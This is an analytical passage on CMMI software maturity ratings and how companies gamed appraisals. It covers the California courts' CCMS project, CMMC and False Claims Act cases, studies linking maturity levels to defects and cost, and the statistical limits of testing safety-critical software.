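A large corporation could have one division appraised and then advertise that division's level in proposals from all its other divisions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that buyers often could not tell which part of a corporation had earned the rating. Even within the appraised unit, the sampling rules did not ensure that the appraisal team saw a fair range of projects, so a company could put forward its best ones.

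Version 1.2 dealt with both problems mainly through disclosure. The statement that lead appraisers complete after each appraisal now had to give the projects and units examined, the type of work they did, the sampling approach and the percentage of projects sampled. Lead appraisers also became more clearly responsible for choosing a representative sample. Contractors that wanted the department to consider a recent appraisal now had to post the statement on a public website, a step that had been optional.

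The department also endorsed the capability profile as a better guide than a single level. These measures help only buyers who read the statement. If Srinivasan was right that nine customers in ten did not ask for proof of a level, few would have studied the list of projects behind it.

### Old ratings and new contracts

Before version 1.2, there was no definite rule for when a rating expired, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that companies treated ratings as permanent. But if 15% of a company's staff leave each year, 61% of the team that earned the rating remain after three years and 44% after five. Version 1.2 limited a rating to three years, after which the company needed a new appraisal under the current rules to claim any level.

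Even a recent rating describes projects that were already running when the appraisers came, while the customer is buying a new one. Some companies rated at level 3 or above did not use their standard processes on new programmes, introduced them late, or applied them inconsistently after winning the contract. Companies are tempted to skip process steps at the start of a project because the team is new, the schedule is already tight, and planning and training cost money before there is anything to deliver.

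Version 1.2 added a requirement to use the standard processes from the start of each project, but appraisers still could not examine projects that had not yet started. If a contractor ignored its standard processes on a new contract, the customer could find out only by checking that contract or waiting for the next appraisal.

### Statistics on trivial processes

Levels 4 and 5 require a company to manage selected processes statistically, but the company chooses which ones. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that some companies chose a single subprocess, while others tried to apply statistics to everything. Neither was the intended use of the model. A software company could, for example, keep sound control charts of how long managers take to approve timesheets, which would not help anyone find defects in the code.

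Sakry described a different shortcut, in which a company hired one statistics expert to do the level 4 work while its project managers carried on as before. At level 5, some companies mistook a brainstorming session about the causes of defects for the statistical analysis the model requires. She quoted a complaint about a vendor: "They say they are Level 5 but don't even act Level 2."

Under version 1.2, the lead appraiser had to verify that the chosen processes related to the company's business objectives. The SEI also introduced separate qualifications for high-maturity appraisers. This was sensible, since one of the ten problems was that the model did not define high maturity clearly. Some undeserved level 5 ratings were probably honest mistakes by appraisers who had misunderstood the model.

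### Appraisers with a stake in the result

Before version 1.2, an employee of the company could lead its appraisal and award its rating. Version 1.2 required the lead appraiser to come from outside the organisation that sponsored the appraisal, but other team members could still be employees.

An outside appraiser can also depend on the company, which chooses who leads the appraisal and pays for it. Sakry warned against picking an "easy" appraiser, and asked whether some appraisers who had been too generous at levels 4 and 5 had misunderstood the model or sold the rating. Garcia, speaking for the SEI in 2006, expected that it would be hard to keep the quality of assessors high for any popular model. She also thought some organisations would always "go for the Level" without changing their behaviour.

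The SEI responded by reviewing the results itself. Under version 1.2, a company could not announce a rating or use it in a formal bid until the SEI had accepted the appraisal. The SEI could therefore reject a bad appraisal, though its reviewers worked from the record the lead appraiser had sent in.

### Whether the repairs worked

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2007 that the integrity of both the model and the appraisals had "been significantly improved". They offered no data, and could not have had much, because companies could still use version 1.1 until 31 August of that year and no rating issued under the three-year rule had yet expired. Repeating the contract management agency's data request after a full cycle of new appraisals would have been a better test.

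The simplest fixes are the easiest to verify. Ratings now expire, and the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Stewardship* says the public website removes each listing after three years. The sampling fix worked much less well. Many companies supplied only the minimum of three projects, and the appraisal method's owners changed its sampling rules again in 2011 and 2018, which suggests they did not think the problem was solved.

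Review before publication also has limits. When the CMMI Institute accepts an appraisal, it confirms that the team followed the method, such as by having a certified leader, giving members the required training and having the lead appraiser submit all the data. The institute can audit any appraisal, but it can also accept one without visiting the company or judging the evidence again.

Some companies claim a rating without being appraised. The CMMI Institute's *False CMMI Certification* (2018) describes frequent reports of forged certificates, often made by officials who were checking bids. Most of the certificates came from firms with no authority to conduct appraisals, four of which the paper names. In other cases, a company had altered a genuine certificate issued to someone else. More rarely, licensed appraisers or their firms had awarded levels to companies they had never appraised,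 and the institute ended their certifications and agreements. The institute published no totals. A buyer can catch most of these forgeries in a few minutes by looking for the company on the public website.

The CMMI Institute's penalties fall mainly on appraisers. Its policy on corrective action, *CMMI Quality* (2025), lists granting inflated levels, guaranteeing a level to a sponsor and knowingly accepting falsified evidence among the violations. Staff score each case by intent, severity and the number of similar violations, then choose a response, from a warning or coaching to permanent loss of certification. They can also reject the appraisal, in which case the institute keeps its fee. A company that provided false evidence can lose its rating, but the policy sets no other penalty for it.

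The original incentive has not gone away. In a message to CMMI users in early 2023, ISACA complained that sponsors still asked for the minimum needed to pass. It had introduced a performance report in which a company lists its business objectives and whether it met them. Appraisal teams were supposed to verify every entry, but ISACA admitted that they were not yet doing so consistently. In its 2025 handbook, ISACA tells government buyers to ask for this report along with the disclosure statement, the final findings and the appraisal's number and expiry date.

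### The California courts

A customer who has only a supplier's general rating to go on can end up with a project that falls short of it. This happened with the California courts' case management system (CCMS), which did not reach level 3 in its 2011 appraisal. The courts' administrators explained in a request for bids, the Judicial Council of California's *Independent CCMS SCAMPI Appraisal* (2011), that Deloitte already had a level 3 rating, but for the wider firm rather than their project. They mentioned this rating as background, not as a condition of Deloitte's contract, and wanted to know whether the project itself met level 3.

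The California State Auditor's *Administrative Office of the Courts* (2011) reports that Deloitte's contract grew from $33 million to $310 million through 102 amendments. When the courts' staff tested the assembled system in December 2009, they found four to five times as many errors as Deloitte had reported. Deloitte's monthly status reports from April to September of that year had contained no sign of quality problems. The company replanned the whole project, which delayed the core system by seven months and the remaining parts by ten.

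An outside consulting firm had been warning the courts' administrators since 2007 about the tight schedule, unclear requirements and incomplete design. The administrators closed the concern about the schedule by accepting the risk, and closed others because the design was nearly finished. For six months they did not pass the firm's monthly reports to the committees overseeing the project. They told the auditor they had been improving the reports' format, but the auditor's expert found only minor differences between the earlier and later reports.

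The auditor recommended an independent review before any court used the system. The administrators hired one firm to appraise the process and another, K3 Solutions, to examine the software. The Administrative Office of the Courts' *Responses to Proposer Questions* (2011) asked the appraisers to keep interviews to a minimum because further delay would be expensive. More than 300 Deloitte staff were working on the system at the time.

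The appraisers from Integrated System Diagnostics found that the project had held no routine formal milestone reviews in its early stages. Problems therefore carried over from one phase into the next, where they were harder and more expensive to fix, and this contributed to the replanning. The project also had no store of past measurements from which to improve its estimates, and the appraisers thought its managers reacted to problems in a way typical of level 2. Such reviews and measurements are central features of level 3, but the project lacked them even though the firm running it had a level 3 rating. The earlier appraisal of Deloitte may still have been accurate for the projects it sampled.

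In the Judicial Council of California's *CCMS Independent Third Party Quality Assurance Reports* (2011), the administrators told legislators that Deloitte's work was largely, though not entirely, in line with level 3. That was defensible, since the project had passed 84% of the practices, but a reader could easily miss that it had failed to reach the level. K3 reached a more favourable verdict after checking 154 of more than 5,000 requirements, running 82 of some 19,000 test scripts and studying the results of 2,112 others. Its reviewers found the architecture sound and the testing comprehensive, and concluded that the system would work as designed.

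The statewide system never went into use. The Judicial Council of California voted to stop deployment on 27 March 2012, after state funding cuts and an estimate that installing it in 11 courts would cost $343 million. "CCMS works. Unfortunately, we don't have the resources to deploy it," the chief justice said in the council's *Judicial Council Votes to Stop Deployment of Statewide Case Management System* (2012). The council put spending on the last two versions at $333.3 million. Courthouse News put the total at $521 million over nine years and reported that trial judges had condemned the project as a boondoggle. Deloitte agreed to pay $16 million for the delay, according to the council's *California Court Case Management System* (2012).

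Cost was the stated reason for the cancellation, and the courts' own management had been poor, so the cancellation should not be blamed on a misleading rating. But the rating gave the courts no warning about the project they were paying for. They discovered the defects by testing the software, and the appraisal that explained some of the causes came 20 months later.

### CMMC and the penalty for a false claim

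The Defense Department faced a similar problem with cybersecurity. From the end of 2017 it required contractors that held sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nobody routinely checked compliance, and a contractor in effect vouched for itself by signing the contract. In July 2019 the department's inspector general reported that the contractors it had audited did not consistently meet the requirements. Some lacked basic protections such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication.

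The department responded in January 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the SEI helped to write. Version 1.0 had five levels, each requiring an outside assessment, and combined security practices with process requirements in the style of CMMI. At level 2 a contractor had to document its practices, at level 3 it needed a plan with resources assigned to it, at level 4 it had to review whether the practices worked, and at level 5 it had to standardise them across the organisation.

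The process requirements lasted less than two years. After a review prompted by more than 850 public comments, the department announced version 2.0 in November 2021. The new version reduced the five levels to three and removed all the process requirements, along with the security practices that were unique to CMMC. The department wanted to lower costs, especially for small firms, and to rely on the NIST standards that contractors already had to follow. It did not say that contractors had gamed the process requirements, and few had been through an assessment by then, but it evidently decided that it could do without them. CMMC now mainly tests whether particular protections are in place.

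| CMMC 2.0 level | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic protections | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | All 110 NIST requirements | The contractor or an outside assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | Level 2 plus 24 stricter requirements | The Defense Contract Management Agency, every three years |

For an outside assessment at level 2, the contractor hires an accredited assessment firm, which examines documents, interviews staff and tests the protections. A firm that advised the contractor on how to prepare cannot assess it. A contractor that scores at least 88 out of 110, and lacks only certain less important protections, has 180 days to put them in place. A private accreditation body oversees the assessment firms. Under an early contract reported by Inside Cybersecurity, the department kept oversight of both the programme and that body. The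 contractor still chooses and pays its assessor, as under CMMI.

The larger difference is what a contractor risks by lying. At every level, a senior official must affirm each year that the company still meets the requirements. If the affirmation is false, the government can sue under the False Claims Act, which covers anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the proceeds. In principle, the Act could also apply to a false CMMI level that helped a company win a federal contract.

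The Justice Department was using the False Claims Act against false cybersecurity claims before CMMC requirements appeared in contracts. In January 2021, MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a cybersecurity score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company its true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and it settled for $4.6 million in March 2025.

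A case against Georgia Tech's research corporation resembled the old trick of advertising another unit's rating. The government alleged that the corporation had reported a score of 98 for a fictitious computing environment, not for any system used for the contracts. The corporation settled for $875,000 in September 2025 without admitting liability. Whistleblowers brought both cases, so the threat of a lawsuit depends heavily on an insider who knows the truth and is willing to report it.

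The department began phasing CMMC into new contracts on 10 November 2025, at first mostly through self-assessment. Under the schedule in its rule, the second phase began on 10 November 2026 and made outside certification at level 2 a normal condition of contracts that involve more sensitive information, although officials may postpone it to a later option period. Level 3 follows in November 2027, and the requirements apply in full from November 2028. As of December 2026, outside certification has been a normal condition of these new contracts for only a few weeks, which is too short a time to show whether certified contractors protect information any better.

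## What maturity levels predict about defects, cost and schedule

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have compared companies' maturity levels with the defects, cost and delivery dates of their software. They are testing whether organisations that score higher go on to perform better. *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* (Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) calls this the predictive validity of a score.

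Most published results favour the model. But a customer who picks a supplier by its level relies on three separate claims: that better process improves results, that a higher level reflects better process, and that a firm's level predicts how its next project will turn out. The evidence is fairly good for the first claim but much weaker for the third, which is the one the customer cares about.

### Early surveys and contract records

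In 1973, before the CMM, Nolan studied the computing budgets of three firms and concluded that computing departments pass through four stages. His model became standard textbook material. El Emam and Goldenson recount that when researchers tested it, they could not confirm most of its predictions, and the supposed signs of maturity did not reliably rise together. They asked whether the CMM was repeating this pattern, since many companies had adopted it before researchers began to study its effects. Hersh, who firmly believed in process improvement, conceded that "we still can't prove it".

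The Software Engineering Institute first studied this question broadly in *After the Appraisal* (Goldenson and Herbsleb, 1995), a survey of 138 people whose organisations had been through a CMM appraisal. Respondents from organisations at higher maturity levels reported better product quality and more success in meeting schedules. Most respondents also called their appraisals accurate and useful. The survey covered far more organisations than the earlier case studies, but it measured opinions. Respondents knew their organisation's level, and anyone who had spent years working to raise it had a reason to believe that the effort paid off.

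Two US Air Force captains, Flowe and Thordahl (1994), used Defense Department contract records to compare contractors' ratings with their cost and schedule performance in *A Correlational Study of the SEI's Capability Maturity Model*. They published the results with Patricia Lawlis the following year. The cost index they used divides the budgeted cost of completed work by its actual cost, so a contractor that has spent $10 million on work budgeted at $8 million scores 0.8. The schedule index divides the budgeted cost of completed work by the budgeted cost of the work due by the same date.

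Higher maturity ratings correlated with better cost and schedule performance in figures taken from contract accounts, which are stronger evidence than a survey. But the cost and schedule indices both measure performance against a plan, so a contractor with a generous budget and a slack timetable scores well even if it is slow and expensive. Neither index measures defects.

Bradford Clark's *Quantifying the Effects of Process Improvement on Effort* (2000) used data from 161 projects to estimate that moving up one maturity level reduces effort by 4% to 11%. The estimate comes from a cost model that adjusts for project size, staff ability and other features of the work. At that rate, a company that climbed from level 1 to level 5 would reduce its effort by 15% to 37%. These reductions are useful, but much smaller than those in most company success stories.

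### A regression on 30 products

The most influential study, *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000), followed one large information technology company over time and examined 30 of its software products. An earlier conference paper, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), describes how a division of the company wrote 3.5 million lines of code for a planning system between 1984 and 1996 and worked hard to improve its processes over those years.

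They estimated three equations together:

- ln(quality) = a₀ + a₁ ln(maturity) + a₂ ln(size) + a₃ ln(complexity) + error
- ln(cycle time) = b₀ + b₁ ln(quality) + b₂ ln(maturity) + b₃ ln(size) + b₄ ln(ambiguity) + error
- ln(effort) = c₀ + c₁ ln(quality) + c₂ ln(maturity) + c₃ ln(size) + c₄ ln(ambiguity) + error

Maturity is the CMM level, cycle time is how long development took, and ambiguity is how unclear the customer's requirements were. Every variable is a logarithm, so each coefficient is the percentage change in the result for a 1% change in the cause. In the 1998 paper, b₁ is −0.45 and c₁ is −0.61, so 1% more quality goes with 0.45% less time and 0.61% less effort. Agrawal and Chari's *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* quotes 1.589 from the later paper for a₁, the effect of maturity on quality.

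Moving from level 2 to level 3 raises the maturity variable by half, so the equation multiplies quality by 1.5^1.589, or 1.90. If quality means the amount of code per defect, a product with 200 defects at level 2 would have about 105 at level 3. The higher quality multiplies cycle time by 1.90^−0.45, or 0.75, which shortens a 12-month project to 9 months. By the same method, effort falls by about a third, from 100 person-months to 67 or 68.

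That estimate of the saving is too high because it leaves out the work of following the extra procedures. The full effect of maturity on effort is a₁c₁ + c₂, or −0.97 + c₂. Harter and colleagues found that c₂ was positive, meaning that higher maturity directly added effort, but that the savings from better quality were larger. The net saving from a move to level 3 is therefore between zero and a third.

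The same equation gives the change in defects for every step:

| Rise in level | Quality multiplied by | Fall in defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 3.01 | 67% |
| 2 to 3 | 1.90 | 47% |
| 3 to 4 | 1.58 | 37% |
| 4 to 5 | 1.43 | 30% |

The gains shrink partly because the analysis uses the logarithm of the maturity level, which treats a move from 1 to 2 as a doubling and a move from 4 to 5 as a 25% increase, although the levels only show order. Harter and colleagues also saw quality improve by less with each new initiative at the firm, so the pattern is probably real, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

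They also found savings outside the development team. They used six years of monthly cost data to study nine supporting activities, such as documentation and quality assurance. In seven of them, better quality was associated with significantly lower costs, mainly because fewer defects meant less retesting and fewer crises for senior managers to resolve.

### Severe defects

Counting defects gives a misspelt label the same weight as a crash. Hewlett-Packard aimed to cut its defects tenfold. In nine years it cut defects per line of code sixfold, but critical and serious ones only 2.5-fold. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, describe this case and ask whether CMM-based improvement also removes mainly the easy defects.

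The study covered 7,545 defects from 20 years of work on an inventory system of 7.7 million lines. The developer and the customer checked each other's severity ratings, and outside teams did the appraisals. Each project received a time-weighted maturity score, so a project that spent six months at level 2 and six at level 3 scored 2.5. The organisation rose from level 1 to level 3 in twelve years, fell to level 2 in the thirteenth, recovered the next year and was at level 5 by the end.

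They used a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the probability that a defect is severe once someone has found it. For defects found after the software went into use, the model gives a project with average characteristics a score of 0.348. The normal distribution converts this to a probability of 64%. One extra level lowers the score by 0.370 to −0.022, which corresponds to 49%. For projects of average complexity, the predicted share of severe defects at each level is:

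| CMM level | Severe share, found in development | Severe share, found in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 80% |
| 2 | 61% | 68% |
| 3 | 58% | 54% |
| 4 | 56% | 39% |
| 5 | 53% | 26% |

The result for software in use is impressive, and it matters more because those defects reach users. The result for development is weak. The unadjusted correlation between maturity and severity in development is −0.009, practically zero, and an effect appears only after adjustment for other project features, with a one-sided p-value of 0.03. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that maturity makes things worse, would give about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

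The benefit in development was also concentrated in difficult projects. On complex projects, the predicted severe share fell from 66% at level 1 to 45% at level 5. It barely changed on simple projects and rose slightly on small ones, from 58% to 61%. Unclear requirements also removed most of the benefit, which makes sense because a disciplined team can still build the wrong thing.

The tables make the evidence look more plentiful than it is, because the defects came from a few dozen projects and all the defects in a project have the same maturity score. The outcome is also a proportion rather than a count, so Harter and colleagues rely on earlier studies to show that the total number of defects falls.

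Those earlier studies seem to come from the same site. The 1998 and 2000 papers and another by Harter and Slaughter all use data from the systems integration division of an information technology company, and the system, dates and researchers overlap. If so, the four papers are one long case study rather than four confirmations. The division would also have been between levels 1 and 3 when it built the 30 products in the 2000 paper, so the last two rows of the defect table above would extend the equation to levels the firm had not yet reached.

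### Companies at level 5

Agrawal and Chari studied only companies at level 5, the top of the scale. They collected data on 37 projects from four companies, nearly all of the projects business software, and tested whether factors such as staff ability, complexity and schedule pressure affected effort, time and defects. Only the size of the software consistently affected all three. They concluded that one of the main benefits of high maturity is that it removes the variation other factors usually cause.

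The theory behind levels 4 and 5 predicts this, but the study can't confirm it. The study had no comparison group at level 1 or 2, where the same factors might have looked equally unimportant. With only 37 projects, a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The four companies were also a convenience sample from the 141 at level 5 worldwide, and firms that agree to open their project records to researchers are probably among the better ones.

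Their models predicted effort and cycle time to within about 12% on average, but the average error for defects was about 49%. For a product with 20 defects in its first three months of use, an error of that size means a forecast of about 10 or 30. So even among firms with the highest rating, a customer who knew the software's size could not closely predict how many defects it would have.

They also quote well-known figures from a Motorola unit, where defects fell from 890 per million lines (in an adjusted unit) at level 2 to about 126 at level 5. This 86% fall is close to the 77% that the equation from the 30 products would give. However, Motorola was running separate programmes to improve quality and speed at the time, so the fall can't all be credited to the maturity model. The unit's level 3 projects were also slightly slower and less productive than its level 2 projects.

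A large relative improvement can still leave many defects. An article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's estimated that a million-line program from a level 5 organisation would probably ship with about 1,000 undiscovered defects, and doubted that such a program could be safe or secure.

### Weak and missing effects

Other studies found weaker evidence. Agrawal and Chari report that Krishnan and Kellner found an effect of process maturity on the number of defects only at the 10% significance level. Chance alone would produce a result that strong in up to one study in ten, so it is suggestive at best.

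*An empirical analysis of productivity and quality in software products* (Krishnan, Kriebel and colleagues, 2000) directly conflicts with the 30-product study on cost. It examined product size, staff ability, process, tools and early investment in design. According to Agrawal and Chari, it found no significant link between process improvement and development cost, although staff ability did predict quality. This fits Bach's complaint that the CMM undervalued skilled people.

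Researchers also tested ISO/IEC 15504, the international standard that grades processes one at a time. El Emam and Birk studied requirements analysis, which establishes what the software must do, in 56 projects around the world. In organisations with more than 50 computing staff, higher capability was associated with higher productivity. In smaller organisations, the evidence for this link was weak. Either the scale measures small organisations badly, or formal practices help them less because their staff can easily talk to each other.

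Most ratings now go to units of a size for which the best study of the question found little benefit. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026) states that 72% of appraised organisational units have 50 employees or fewer. Some of these units may belong to large companies, so the study's finding may not apply to all of them.

### Why the comparisons can mislead

Companies choose whether to pursue a maturity level. A firm with steady profits, patient managers and low staff turnover is more likely to spend two years on process improvement, and it would probably deliver better software anyway. Success may also lead to higher maturity, because a firm whose projects are on time can spare people to write procedures. Flowe and Thordahl's correlation would appear in either case. Clark's adjustments for staff and product reduce the problem, but he could adjust only for what the cost model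 measures.

The great strength of the Harter studies is that they follow one firm, which avoids comparisons between good and bad companies. The hiring policy, programming language and management structure stayed much the same. But as maturity rose, people also came to know the system better and computers improved. In the 2011 study, team experience, turnover and size had no significant effect, but the model has no term for the passage of time. The drop back to level 2 in the thirteenth year helps a little to separate the effect of maturity from that of time, but a single drop is limited evidence. A larger uncertainty is whether a result from one division holds elsewhere.

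Publication adds a further bias, because companies whose quality improves are more likely to talk about it than companies that spend the same money and see no improvement. Agrawal and Chari cite a Software Engineering Institute report in which Boeing Australia cut its work by 60% and Lockheed Martin raised productivity by 30%. Both figures may be accurate, but nobody knows how many unsuccessful programmes should be averaged with them. The institute also created the model, and its staff did much of the early research.

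Unterkalmsteiner, Gorschek and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation and Measurement of Software Process Improvement*, reviewed 148 studies and found little agreement on what to measure. About half compared results before and after the improvement programme, and few considered what else might have changed. The reviewers still thought there was plenty of evidence of benefits. That conclusion is reasonable given so many favourable results, but a bias shared by many of the studies could have skewed them in the same direction.

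A final difficulty is that the rating describes an organisation, while defects and delays are recorded for projects. If a highly rated firm ignores its standard process on some projects, a study that uses the firm's level will mix disciplined and undisciplined work, which usually makes a real effect look smaller. Gaming the rating has the same result. Poor measurement may therefore explain some of the weak findings, and good process could matter more than the studies suggest. That would give engineers more reason to follow good process, but it wouldn't help a customer who has only the rating to go by.

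| Study | What it handles well | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Goldenson and Herbsleb | Covers many organisations | Respondents judged their own results |
| Flowe and Thordahl | Uses contract records | Better firms may seek higher levels |
| Clark | Adjusts for size, staff and product | Unmeasured differences between firms |
| Harter and colleagues, 2000 | Same firm throughout; measured results | One firm; other changes over time |
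| Harter and colleagues, 2011 | The same, with audited severity and a score for each project | One firm; few changes of level |
| Agrawal and Chari | Four firms; project data | No lower levels to compare |
| El Emam and Birk | Grades the process the project used | Projects reported their own performance |

No study in the table deals with every problem. The obvious remedy is an experiment in which randomly chosen firms or divisions start the programme two years before the others. None of the studies did this because, as Curtis joked, few volunteer for a control group. All of the studies appeared by 2012, before the current versions of the model and the appraisal method.

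### The CMMI Institute's performance reports

The largest recent body of data comes from the performance reports that accompany each appraisal, in which companies give before-and-after measurements. The CMMI Institute collects the results in an annual technical report, whose 2026 edition covers 83,379 objectives from 24,246 appraisals between 2020 and 2025. Its headline figure of "92% goal achievement" combines the 88% of objectives that units had met with another 4% that they expected to meet soon. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2025) reached its 91% in the same way, by adding 4% to 87%.

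The appraised units chose their own goals, so the success rate measures how well companies match their promises to their results. That is a useful skill, but it is different from producing good software. A cautious manager who promises a 3% improvement and achieves it counts as a success, while an ambitious one who promises 30% and achieves 20% counts as a failure. A company that wants to look successful can also leave out goals it doubts it will meet.

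The success rate rose from 81% for 2019 to 2021, as reported in ISACA's *CMMI Performance Continues to Impress, Improve*, to 84.4% in ISACA's later *Organizations Worldwide Reduced Cost Variance, Improved Productivity Over Past Two Years*. Companies may have become better at improving, or better at choosing goals they could meet, but the published totals don't show which.

The average gains are harder to interpret, because the two latest editions disagree:

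| Average improvement | 2025 edition, summary | 2025 edition, detailed pages | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-time delivery | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| Overall productivity | 24% | 15% | 13% |
| Customer satisfaction | 18% | 9% | 8% |
| Schedule variance | 15% | 8% | 13% |
| Defect density | 26% | 22% | 22% |

About 80% of the objectives in the 2026 edition were already in the 2025 edition, so new data can't explain why the headline gain in on-time delivery halved. The institute excluded the highest 5% of values from its 2025 statistics and the highest 10% from its 2026 statistics. The larger exclusion should have lowered the averages, but the figure for schedule variance is higher than in the earlier detailed pages. In the 2025 edition, the institute also praised companies for achieving 76% of their technical objectives. That number appears to be a mistake, because 76% is also the share of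 technical objectives that concerned schedules and deadlines, whether or not companies met them.

Even perfect figures would not show that CMMI caused the gains. A company tends to set a goal for whatever has recently gone wrong, and a bad year is often followed by an ordinary one. Suppose a firm normally delivers 85% of its work on time but managed only 78% last year. It makes on-time delivery a goal and returns to 85% without changing its process. It can now report a 9% improvement, the same as the average in the 2026 edition.

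Companies that don't use CMMI also buy better tools and replace bad managers, and many of them improve. To estimate what CMMI adds, the institute would need data on similar goals at similar companies that did not use it. It can't use its own data to compare high levels with low ones, because 75% of appraisals in 2025 were for level 3, 24% were for level 5, and only 1% were for all other levels combined.

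ISACA says that three lead appraisers raised the same objection when they wrote in 2022 to question the data. They asked, among other things, how anyone could state that CMMI was the reason companies met their goals. ISACA called this "a fair point", but replied that appraisal teams must verify the entries. Verification would show that the improvement happened, but not what caused it.

### From a firm's level to its next project

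The studies make a fairly strong case that better process reduces defects, at least on large, complex projects with clear requirements. The 20-year study, the Motorola figures and the theory all support this, and it would be odd if peer review and change control made no difference. The effect on cost is less certain. In the studies that compared many projects, estimated savings range from nothing to perhaps a tenth per maturity level, and the extra procedures offset part of the savings from better quality.

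Whether a higher level reflects better process depends on who awarded it and why. The Harter studies used outside appraisers and followed the division as its level fell once and rose several times, so the levels probably reflected real practice. A supplier that needs level 3 to bid for a contract may have gamed its appraisal, and researchers who rely on published ratings cannot tell which suppliers did this.

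A firm's rating also may not describe the project a customer gets. Suppose that moving from level 2 to level 3 cuts defects from 200 to 105, but only three in five of a level 3 firm's new projects follow the standard process, and the rest work as they would have at level 2. The firm's average is then 143 defects, a reduction of 28% instead of 47%. Each customer gets a project with either about 105 defects or about 200, and the rating is the same for both. The California courts were in this position with Deloitte, because the wider firm had a level 3 rating but the courts' project did not reach that level.

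Variation between projects makes the forecast even worse. Agrawal and Chari's models missed the number of defects by about half even when every firm was at level 5, so two suppliers at the same level can deliver software with very different numbers of defects. Customers now routinely face this problem, because nearly all appraised units aim for level 3 or level 5. If every bidder is at level 3, a customer can't use the level to choose between them.

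A maturity level is therefore best treated as modest evidence of how a project will turn out. It may help a customer who is buying something large and well specified and knows nothing else about the supplier. A customer who can see the supplier's records can learn more from the defects, costs and delivery dates of the last few projects by the team that would do the work. Any supplier that deserves CMMI level 2 should have those figures, since measurement is one of the process areas at that level.

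## Whether evidence about a developer can replace evidence about its product

A customer who distrusts a supplier's maturity level can test the delivered software, as the California courts did. Test results are product evidence, which shows how the product behaves, while a maturity level is process evidence, which shows how the organisation works. Some software must fail so rarely that nobody can run enough tests to show that it is safe. This is the best reason for a regulator to look at the developer as well, even when a product is dangerous and product evidence seems the obvious choice.

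### How many tests are enough

Suppose the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor must fail less than once per 10,000 times the plant needs it. Engineers call each of these times a demand. Testers simulate many emergencies, the software passes every test, and they want to know when they can stop.

If the software fails on each demand with probability p, and no demand affects the next, it passes n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used this reasoning to calculate the probability of at least one failure, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The testers need enough trials that software right at the limit, with p = 0.0001, would have a 95% chance of failing at least once:

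- 1 − 0.9999^n = 0.95
- 0.9999^n = 0.05
- n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

After about 30,000 trials without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the general rule that showing a failure probability below p takes 3 ÷ p trials without a failure for 95% confidence and 4.6 ÷ p for 99%. If the software fails on trial 20,000, the developers will repair it and the testers should start counting again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

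Running thirty thousand trials may be feasible. They take three weeks at one a minute, but 82 years at one a day. Much stricter requirements are impractical to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

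The calculation also assumes that the trials contain the same mix of situations as real use, and that the testers notice every failure. Ladkin describes developers who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that their software had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended, a problem that no number of trials without a jammer would have revealed.

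### What a good process could add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how likely software is to keep running without failure if an observer knows only that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer can be confident of a million hours after testing for 1,000 only if they already had good reason to expect a million before the test began.

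*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposed experiments to check a theory of how process evidence could justify confidence in software. According to the theory, a developer who follows a demanding standard gives assessors some confidence that the software has no faults. Software without faults never fails, however long it runs, so if the assessors are rightly 90% confident that a program is fault-free, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing.

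An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose the developer's process justifies 90% confidence that a program is fault-free, and that a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 demands. The faulty version would survive 3,000 trials with probability 0.999^3000, or 0.0497. If the program passes all 3,000, the probability that it is fault-free rises to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0497) ≈ 99.5%.

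An assessor who started from even odds would reach only 95% with the same tests. But if the faulty version fails only once in 100,000 demands, 3,000 trials provide almost no evidence, and an assessor who started at 90% stays close to 90%. That confidence is justified only if the initial 90% was justified.

That figure is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded every time so far. If an observer starts with no opinion about its success rate, then after n successful projects the expected chance of success on the next one is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A developer would need eight fault-free products in a row to reach the 90% in the example, and 9,998 to reach 99.99%. Nobody can know that the eight earlier products were fault-free, only that no fault has been found in them yet.

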